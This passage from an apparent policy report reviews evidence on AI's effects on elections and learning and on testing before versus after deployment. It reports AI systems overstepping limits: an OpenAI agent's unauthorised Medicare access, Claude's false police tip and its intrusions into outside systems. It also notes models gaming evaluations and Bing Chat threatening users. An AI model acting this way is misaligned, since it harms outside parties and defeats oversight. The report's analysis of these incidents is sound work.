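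A shift on a rating scale also doesn't translate directly into votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 still opposes the candidate. But some people do change sides. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Loyalty to a party may be harder to shift than opposition to a policy. Participants in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect could be larger or smaller on people who don't know.

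The chatbot's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. If canvassers would otherwise have talked to the same voters and moved the lead by 3 points, the chatbot adds only 1 point among those voters and 0.05 points overall. If both parties have equally persuasive chatbots that reach the same number of voters, their effects on the result roughly cancel out, but any false beliefs they spread do not cancel out.

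Ordinary polling can't detect effects this small. AP-NORC's September poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points, more than ten times the 0.2 points in the example. A field experiment has a better chance because it compares people the campaign tried to reach with similar people it left alone. US public records show who voted, though not for whom, so researchers could randomly assign voters to an AI conversation or the usual text messages and then compare turnout. If about half of the voters turn out, the trial needs roughly 9,800 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. To detect a 0.2-point difference across a whole electorate, it would need nearly a million in each.

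### Counting synthetic content

Reviews of the 2024 elections found less deceptive AI content than many people had feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases that *WIRED* magazine had collected from around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases in the UK general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

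These three figures measure different things, and none measures the share of voters who saw a fake. The *WIRED* collection includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported. Meta's percentage depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and whether they recognised AI content.

People who expect small effects think the low counts fit what researchers know about misinformation generally. A crudely edited video or a real photograph with a false caption can serve the same purpose as a deepfake, and people tend to share false stories that support what they already believe. On this view, making fakes easier to make adds little because existing methods already met the demand.

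By 2026 the tools were better and cheaper. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) describes manipulated videos, images and audio as already proliferating ahead of the midterms. A rising count could reflect more deception, but also more jokes and more people looking for fakes. Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held days before the vote, still lists the technology's reliability and effectiveness among the fundamental questions that remain.

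Critics of the small-effects view respond that counts of AI use in elections mainly cover public material. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns in India and Brazil use messaging apps such as WhatsApp heavily, and that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Outsiders see these messages only if a recipient shares them. In January 2024, for example, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The calls became known because recipients complained.

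Chatbots' answers are just as hard to observe. In October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found that the firm's numbers had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 midterm races. A count of fake videos and posts would miss those answers, even though people who asked sincere questions received invented figures.

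National reviews can also overlook effects on local races. Suppose a fake recording circulates before a council election with 3,000 voters, 30% of them hear it, and it shifts the lead among those listeners by 2 percentage points that last until the vote. The overall lead changes by 18 votes, which could decide a contest that small. A national review might count the recording as one minor case, or miss it altogether if no local newspaper covered it.

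### A slow loss of trust

The critics' broadest argument is that the damage builds up even if no single fake succeeds. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) warned of a "steady erosion of the truth" through hundreds of small mistakes in chatbots' answers, which could frustrate some voters into giving up. Fakes can also make real evidence easier to deny, since a politician caught on camera can claim the recording is AI-made.

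Some indicators of trust have moved in the direction this argument predicts. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that 63% of Americans say it is easy to find out how to register to vote, down from 71% in 2024. Only 34% have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in official certifications of election results. But 46% were extremely or very concerned that the federal government would publicly discredit or question results, which could lower trust even without AI.

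Surveys about AI itself have a different weakness, which is that they measure attitudes. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that only 8% of Californians surveyed in summer 2025 were very confident of telling real from fake content online. This measures confidence rather than skill, and a cautious person may be harder to fool than a confident one. Democracy Works cites a March 2026 survey in which about half of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI would discourage voting or spread wrong voting information. Warnings about deepfakes may have contributed to that concern as much as deepfakes did.

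The evidence favors the view that AI had small effects on the national elections of 2024, because a fake that changed a national result would probably have had to reach so many people that somebody would have noticed. The case for small effects is weaker for local races and private channels, and weaker still for 2026, when far more people could get political information from a chatbot. The claim that synthetic content erodes trust remains largely untested. It would gain support if people who saw the most synthetic content later lost more trust than similar people who saw little.

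Measuring AI's effects on elections requires data on what people actually see. Weidinger and colleagues point to a study that used nationally representative records of mobile, desktop and television use to estimate how much fake news Americans consumed, and suggest extending the approach to synthetic content. Researchers could ask the same panel to donate some of their messages and chatbot conversations, and survey them about trust before and after an election. People who see more fakes may already differ from those who see few, so the researchers would also need to vary exposure at random, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of the panel a tool that filters out known fakes.

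## Measuring effects on education

Schools record each pupil's results, but AI makes many of those results harder to interpret. A good essay used to be fair evidence that its writer had learned something, but a pupil can now use a chatbot to hand in better work while learning less. Researchers therefore need to distinguish between pupils' performance with AI, their later performance without it, and their long-term attainment, such as results in exams that cover several years of teaching.

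### The Turkish mathematics trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) measured the same pupils' performance with and without help. The trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with questions much like the practice problems. Practice and exam marks both counted towards their grades.

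The classes differed only in the help available during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had a hidden prompt with the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
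|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the chatbot groups are the first group's average plus the estimated effects. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points out of 100. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about three points worse to two points better, so the safeguards prevented most of the harm without producing a clear benefit.

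Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message ten times for each problem, the model was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam questions, which suggests that wrong answers were not the main problem. Pupils with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not.

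The trial can't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and supplied teachers' advice. It also tested pupils minutes after they practised, and the model they practised with is now more than three years old. A current model would get far more of the problems right, which would probably raise practice scores further and might make copying more tempting.

### Trials that found gains

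Several later trials found that people learned more with AI. One of them, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools either immediately or a term later. The tools included coaches that asked questions, exam practice and simulated business meetings.

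Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in classes with AI than in classes without it, relative to each class's results in earlier years (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). Students took these exams without AI, usually on paper in a supervised room. The result applies to a whole package, which included technical support and an instructor keen enough to redesign a course. An instructor who both builds the practice tool and sets the exam may make the two similar, even unintentionally. Course ratings and student engagement did not detectably change, so a university that tracked only those would have missed the gain.

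Students can also learn from an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them could use AI. When all the students took a test without AI immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

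The benefit seemed to depend on what students used the chatbot for. Those who had it write for them produced much better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains on the test. But students chose how to use the chatbot, and only about half a dozen used it only for writing. Better evidence comes from six experiments collected by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same AI tool for study. Later test scores rose in four of the six.

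The fixed time limit may also explain why this trial found a gain. Most students in both groups used nearly all of the 35 minutes, so those with AI used the time it saved them to read and search. A pupil who finishes early at home can stop instead.

Researchers have built a benchmark that measures learning gains. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It found the gains from AI and human tutoring equivalent, meaning they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is generous, because the average effect was only 0.19 standard deviations when Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning.

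### When pupils choose their own tools

Few trials last long enough to measure attainment, so most evidence on it comes from records of ordinary use. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. It compared pupils before and after they started using AI with pupils who never did. After about six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher and time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

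Scores on entrance exams for high school and university, which test several years of work, fell by about 7% on average. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated losses were 24% on the high school exams and 18% on the university exams. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* warns that such losses could far outweigh the gains from carefully controlled uses of AI.

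The two groups had almost identical results before AI, which supports the comparison. But pupils reported in June 2025 when they had started using AI, and some may have misremembered. Some may also have turned to AI because they had begun to lose interest in school. The two-year estimates rest on pupils who started by mid-2023, when few in the county used AI. The effects are very large, about 0.7 standard deviations in a typical single subject on the monthly exams, and trials rarely find effects close to that size in either direction.

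American data show no such loss. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) uses the drop in ChatGPT use during the summer holidays of 2023 and 2024 to identify areas where pupils relied on it. After adjusting for lasting differences between states, the study found no meaningful difference between high school scores in those areas and scores elsewhere. Regional averages can hide small effects, though. If the share of pupils using ChatGPT were ten percentage points higher in one area than in another, and each user's score fell by 0.1 standard deviations, the averages would differ by only 0.01. With losses as large as those in China, they would differ by 0.07, which would be much easier to detect.

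### What the Stanford review found

So far, few studies can separate AI's effect from other causes. In a Stanford University review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 such studies among the 1,686 papers in their collection. To qualify, a study had to assign people at random or use a carefully chosen comparison group. The groups also had to be similar at the start, and the study had to measure outcomes reliably and in the same way for both.

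Of the 868 papers published between October 2025 and June 2026, 201 were randomised trials or used a comparison group without random assignment. A language model screened 185 of these and rejected 104. Researchers read the other 97, including 16 the model had not screened, and accepted 32. With the 20 from their previous review, this made a total of 52. That total is not a precise count of the sound research in the field, because the model may have rejected some good studies and most papers in the collection are preprints.

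Pupils generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work, though neither use helped consistently. ImpactBench builds the same distinction into its scoring, treating help with a pupil's reasoning as desirable and doing the task without teaching as undesirable. The studies that Walker and colleagues summarise show how much results vary:

- In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 gained 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics over eight weeks when teachers built an AI tutor into half of their lessons. Pupils who were already ahead gained more.
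- In 20 US schools, 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 practised on the same mathematics platform with or without an AI tutor. This is the comparison missing from the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo. The tutor slowed practice and did not improve overall results on a later test.
- In Brazil, undergraduates who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.
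- Among 199 US college students, those who got the answer and an explanation at once later did better than those whose chatbot gave hints first.

The last result is a reason not to conclude from the Turkish trial that a good tutor must always withhold answers. GPT Tutor's hints drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems, while the American chatbot wrote its own hints.

Most of the studies of students were in universities. Only five of the 28 new ones were in US schools, and none of those listed focuses on the first years of primary school. The new research also covers science and computing more than literacy or mathematics. A few follow-ups found gains lasting up to a week, but the review found no good evidence on whether gains last much longer, and little on whether AI widens or narrows gaps between pupils.

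Another risk of slow trials is that the tool tested may no longer exist by the time the results come out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes rapid randomised trials that schools can repeat as a product changes. Its example compares Medly, an AI tutor for science exams taken at 16 in England, with pupils' usual revision. However, such trials are designed to measure effects over weeks rather than years.

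### Indicators for a school system

Unaided test scores are the best single indicator if the test and the people taking it stay the same. AI can change both. If a school replaces take-home essays with supervised ones, average marks may fall from 70 to 60 even though pupils know as much as before. If teachers respond to weaker work by setting easier exams, marks may hold steady while learning declines. Strömberg and colleagues checked for this by using exams common to the whole county, and found a similar loss. A school system can also check for it by keeping a set of supervised questions unchanged from year to year.

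The format of an exam can also change who takes it. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes a university course that usually had about 30 students. Enrolment rose to 86 after the professor announced an exam that students would take unsupervised, on their honour. Eighteen later dropped the course and nine more skipped the final, which left 59. Comparing their average with the previous year's would provide little evidence about teaching.

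**The gap between coursework and exam marks** can reveal work that students did not do themselves. In a university mathematics course, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) randomly gave 75 of 153 students earlier access to an AI assistant. Their homework scores were 2.6 points higher than the other students' after adjustment for earlier homework, but they averaged 70.0 on the next exam, compared with 71.5 for the others. The exam difference could easily be due to chance.

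A related indicator is the correlation between the two marks. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.50 in business calculus but only 0.19 to 0.29 in a more advanced course. The lower correlation may be due to copying, or to homework marks that are nearly all too high to predict anything. Schools should therefore publish the spread of marks beside the correlation, along with figures from before chatbots. The gap between the two marks is also likely to shrink if teachers stop setting work that AI can do, whether or not pupils learn more.

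**Time on task** is easy to collect from learning software but hard to interpret. In China, AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores, while those who finished exceptionally fast did badly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform, to compare text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph-based problems. After ChatGPT's release, older students working without supervision spent less time on the text problems. In supervised tests of what they remembered, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. If 75% of students would otherwise get a question right, a drop of that size would lower the share to about 69%.

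But a shorter session could also mean that a good explanation saved a pupil an hour of confusion. The US school trial found that a tutor can slow pupils down without teaching them more. Software also keeps counting time when a pupil leaves the room. Time data is most useful as a reason to check the supervised results of pupils whose habits have suddenly changed.

Teacher workload matters for its own sake, but time saved is not evidence of better teaching. Walker and colleagues cite a trial with 259 science teachers in England, in which ChatGPT cut lesson preparation by 25 minutes a week, or 31%, with no detected loss of quality. The 31% applies only to preparation for the classes in the study, and 25 minutes is about 1% of a 40-hour week. A school would also need to know whether teachers spent the saved time with pupils, went home earlier or checked homework for AI use.

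In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, giving teachers access to an AI assistant lowered their pupils' motivation and confidence but did not change average exam scores. Scores fell among pupils of the lower-performing teachers. Teachers mostly used the tool to generate materials, which they accepted with little revision.

Differences between pupil groups can narrow without weaker pupils benefiting. In the earlier Turkish trial, both chatbots brought pupils' practice scores closer together, but not their exam scores. A gap also narrows if stronger pupils get worse, and in China high achievers lost the most. If one group's unaided average falls from 80 to 70 while another's stays at 60, the gap halves even though neither group has improved. Studies should therefore report each group's scores alongside the gap, as well as the number of pupils who missed the test.

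### School restrictions as a natural experiment

A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not arrange, such as a new law, to compare people it affects with similar people it does not. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions that might allow such a comparison. Education Week reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

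To estimate how New York's scores would have changed without the ban, researchers could start with the city's high schools, which it does not cover. But older pupils take different exams and may be on a different trend, so researchers would also need the same two age groups in similar cities without a ban. Suppose middle school scores rise by 3 points in New York and 2 elsewhere, while high school scores rise by 1 point in both. The estimated effect is

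(3 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 1 point.

Los Angeles has no exempt age group, so its pupils can be compared only with those in other districts. These should preferably be in California, where pupils take the same state tests. For either city, researchers would need:

- several years of supervised test scores from before the restriction, by grade, to check that the city and its comparison districts had been changing at the same pace
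- anonymous surveys of AI use at school and at home, before and after, in all of the districts
- records of pupils who moved, changed school or missed the test
- the dates of other changes, such as a new curriculum or a ban on phones

A district can block chatbots on its own computers but not on a pupil's phone at home, so without the surveys, a finding that a ban had no effect would be impossible to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 54% of US middle and high school pupils said they used AI for school. If a ban lowered that share by only ten percentage points, the district's average might barely change even if the pupils who gave up AI benefited.

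The study of ChatGPT use across the US also looked at grades 3 to 5, where few children were likely to be using ChatGPT for schoolwork. This suggests another way to check the effect of a ban, which is to compare younger and older pupils. If both groups' scores changed by the same amount after a ban, something other than the ban would probably be responsible.

New York has enough pupils to make its average score precise, but it is still only one case. Scores in any city can move for local reasons, so researchers should apply the same calculation to cities that did not change their policy and see how often an equally large effect appears. With 19 comparison cities, New York would have a one in 20 chance of showing the largest rise by luck alone.

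### Fewer computer science students

Enrolment is also an education indicator, but it may respond more to what students expect from the job market than to what happens in class. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports National Student Clearinghouse figures showing that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, enrolment in the field fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes.

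Total enrolment changes more slowly than students' choices, because it includes people who chose their subject years ago. If a four-year degree has 25 students in each year, and 25 graduate but only 13 start, enrolment falls from 100 to 88. A 12% fall could therefore mean that the number of new students had almost halved. It could also mean that existing students had switched subjects, so a useful indicator would report new entrants and switchers separately.

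Worries about AI are a plausible cause, given the weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to it. But students may also be reacting to layoffs at technology companies, or choosing related degrees that the statistics count separately. Visa rules could matter for graduate programmes, which enrol many students from abroad. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask applicants which subjects they had considered, what they expected each to pay, and whether they expected AI to reduce programming jobs. They could then check whether applicants who expected fewer programming jobs were more likely to choose another subject.

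Even a clear link between AI and students' choice of subject would show only what students expect of the job market. Most of those who started in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, when employers may need fewer programmers, or may have too few because so many students chose another subject.

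## Whether evidence after deployment can replace tests before it

Evidence from schools, elections and payrolls usually arrives late, but it shows what happened to people, which no test before release can do. A company that can monitor millions of conversations could in principle skip most of its testing, release a system and correct whatever goes wrong. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm occurs before anyone notices and whether the company can undo it.

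### The case for learning from use

Real use includes conditions that tests leave out. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note that a deployed model is only one part of a larger system, that users change their behaviour in response to it, and that people find uses nobody planned for. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse in 2016. Real use also covers far more situations than any test. ImpactBench has 4,854 scenarios, while a chatbot used ten million times a day would be used that many times in about 42 seconds.

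Effects also differ from place to place. AI tutors raised mathematics results in Sierra Leone but not in a trial across 20 US schools, so the Sierra Leone result would have been a poor guide to the effect in the US.

Tests can also miss some of a system's capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often recognise test settings and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Many benchmarks also become much less useful within months.

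Finally, testing takes time, which can delay benefits. The Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening took almost five years. If such screening turns out to save lives, some women who went without it during those years could have been saved.

All of this shows that tests before release are incomplete, but it would justify dropping them only if evidence from use arrived early enough to prevent most of the harm. Vadlamani and colleagues themselves want audits throughout a system's life, including during development.

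### What waiting costs

Monitoring detects a harm only after somebody has suffered it. That is acceptable for a confusing hint, which a tutor can correct the next day, but much harder to accept when the harm can't be undone. A medical error can be fatal, and no authority will rerun an election because a chatbot gave some voters the wrong date.

A good record can be falsely reassuring. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine launches before the disaster on its tenth in 1986. Nine launches without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 28% per launch, at the 95% confidence level.

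Some harms, such as the cancers that screening missed in Sweden, take years to appear, and unemployment responds to a change later than hiring does. People may also disagree about what the data mean. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly labelled people as high risk. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for each group, which is a different standard of fairness. More data could not have settled that argument, but choosing the standard before deployment would have helped.

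Withdrawing a system also gets harder as people come to depend on it. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the dilemma in the early 1980s. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite Collingridge for the point that finding risks early allows more thorough and cheaper remedies.

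People can quickly come to depend on AI, as METR found when many software developers were unwilling to give it up for its second trial. If anyone can download a model, complete withdrawal is practically impossible because the model's developer can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

### Does demanding evidence favour some harms?

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that waited for proof of harm before acting would systematically neglect harms that are difficult to study. For example, a tester can easily catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic group, and a developer can train it to stop, but subtler associations between groups and traits often remain and are harder to detect. In schools, an auditor could count an AI tutor's wrong answers in an afternoon, but a loss of independent thinking among students might take years to measure.

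Evidence also depends on what companies choose to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on the incident.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a particular use is a substantive rule, while requirements to register a model, keep records or report incidents are process rules. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such policies, including outside risk assessments, reports on monitoring after deployment and protection for whistleblowers.

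Their opponents reply that rules made without evidence have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who wants no new regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. They also quote an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. For example, a law requiring every AI tutor to give hints before answers might have reduced learning for students like those in the US college trial.

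The two sides are closer than they sound, because Bommasani and colleagues also call for registration, monitoring and incident reports, though they don't give regulators a particular role. The remaining disagreement is largely about cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, but offer no figures. Their claim is plausible for the largest developers, which have already promised to do many of the same things, but less so for a small company that would have to hire someone to do the paperwork.

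### How many trials, and how many harms

Two invented calculations show what each method can catch. Suppose a chatbot causes harm once in 100,000 uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all pass without harm is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

If a harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 trials on average, a tester needs about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For any rare harm, the number of trials needed for that chance is about three divided by the harm's frequency.

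A computer can run 300,000 trials, but somebody has to judge the results, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. An automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would raise about 3,000 false alarms, compared with roughly three real cases. The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other, and rewordings of the same few questions would not be independent.

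Now suppose the company skips the test and people use the chatbot ten million times a day. It causes 100 harms a day. If people report 2% of them, the company receives two reports a day. If it acts after 30 reports, it acts on day 15, after 1,500 harms. More generally,

harms before action = reports needed ÷ share reported + harms per day × days of further delay.

The first part of the formula doesn't depend on the number of users. With a tenth as many, the company would take 150 days to get 30 reports, but the same 1,500 harms would occur. If people reported 20% of harms, the company would act after 150 harms instead of 1,500. Acting on three reports instead of 30 would reduce that further, to 15, but cause more false alarms. The second part covers the time spent investigating and fixing the problem, and nine days of that would add 900 harms.

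The table varies the frequency, reporting and threshold, still with ten million uses a day and no further delay. The results are averages.

| Harm | Frequency | Share reported | Reports needed | Random trials needed | Harms before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing hint | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000, in 7 hours |
| Advice that loses someone money | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 30 | 300,000 | 1,500, in 15 days |
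| Gradual loss of a skill | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 30 | Short trials can't detect it | 300,000, in 8 years |
| Serious injury | 1 in 10 million | 50% | 1 | 30 million | 2, in 2 days |
| Disaster with many deaths | 1 in 10 billion | 100% | 1 | 30 billion | 1, in about 3 years |

Monitoring is enough for the confusing hints, although a test with 3,000 trials is cheap enough to run anyway. For the financial advice, whether monitoring is enough depends on how much each mistake costs. If each one costs someone $20, the total loss is $30,000 and the company can refund it. At $20,000 each, the loss is $30 million, and 300,000 trials before deployment seem well worth their cost.

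Neither method works for the gradual loss of a skill, because people rarely notice it and a brief trial ends too soon. Detecting it requires regularly testing people without the AI's help, along with a comparison group. Even perfect monitoring would be useless for the disaster, because the first report would come after the deaths. No one can run 30 billion realistic trials either, so evaluators have to search for the danger deliberately. They can check whether the system can carry out the steps that would lead to the disaster, and whether its safeguards survive a determined attack.

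A deliberate search also helps with less dramatic harms. Suppose the once-in-100,000 harm arises only when people ask about combining two particular medicines, which happens in one use in a thousand. The chatbot then causes harm in one in a hundred of those uses, so about 300 trials with such questions are enough. But it is hard to know in advance which questions to try.

### Two incidents from 2026

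On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

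OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to tell the agency. A rule requiring disclosure within three days of discovery would have informed the agency at least 26 days sooner, but it would not have shortened the time before discovery.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information. The political consequences were larger. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review,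 and the case for an AI safety law in 2027 became stronger.

In the second incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police said that such cases involve grieving families and that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information.

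Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right, but the impact in Philadelphia was small partly because of luck. A more convincing tip could have reached detectives and wasted their time, or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

Neither incident happened clearly before or after deployment. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the Medicare breach involved an internal model during training, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic had set a model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In both cases, work that was supposed to stay inside the company affected other people.

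Even a test designed to be isolated can affect outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was found only in August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

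Monitoring and the duty to report incidents should therefore begin as soon as a system can reach anything outside the laboratory. A duty that began at public release would not have covered the Medicare breach. Two useful indicators would be the number of days from an incident to its discovery and the number from discovery to disclosure. Both leave out incidents that companies haven't found yet, so recent figures will look better than they should.

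### What each kind of evidence adds to the other

Usage data can show which tests are missing. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) give the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs would miss this problem, so developers could add a test of how readable the code is. Developers can also use logs to find the risky questions, such as those about combining medicines, that make a test with 300 trials possible.

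Impact data can also show which tests are worth keeping. If a ministry has benchmark scores for twenty AI tutors and later measures how much each one helps pupils, it can drop the benchmarks that didn't predict which tutors helped. But such comparisons can mislead when a test has led to a precaution. Suppose a test finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the company adds a filter, and no one is harmed. The test will then look like a false alarm. To judge it fairly, researchers need to know how often the filter blocked something, or what happened with a similar product that had no filter.

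Tests can warn of a risk when waiting for evidence from use would be indefensible. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had to decide before results were available from the laboratory trial with novices, which found no significant benefit.

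A warning can still come too late. Developers often look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability may appear at the same time as its precursor, or after it but before the next test. They conclude that evaluations can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but cannot guarantee safety before then.

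Tests also help explain changes after release. Suppose complaints about an AI tutor's hints double in the month after an update. If the old and new versions score the same on a fixed set of pupils' mistakes, the update is a less likely cause, and the school authority should check whether more pupils are using the tutor or whether complaining has become easier. The authority can compare the two versions only if it has the old version's scores or can still run that version.

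### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a system to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. According to the formula, this does not automatically reduce the number of harms that occur before the developer acts. With 1% of the users, the chatbot in the example would cause one harm a day instead of 100. But if people still reported 2% of harms and the company still waited for 30 reports, it would act after 1,500 days and the same 1,500 harms.

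A small deployment stage is valuable because delays lead to less harm and close supervision is practical. Nine days of investigation would add nine harms instead of 900. If the company contacted users afterwards, learned of half the harms and paused after three reports, it would stop after about six days and six harms. A company that expands just because few complaints have arrived gets little of this benefit.

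The stage must also include enough uses for the harm to appear. At 100,000 uses a day, the harm has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in three days, though it may go unreported. The first users should resemble later ones, since enthusiasts who volunteer for a new product may use it more skilfully than the general public.

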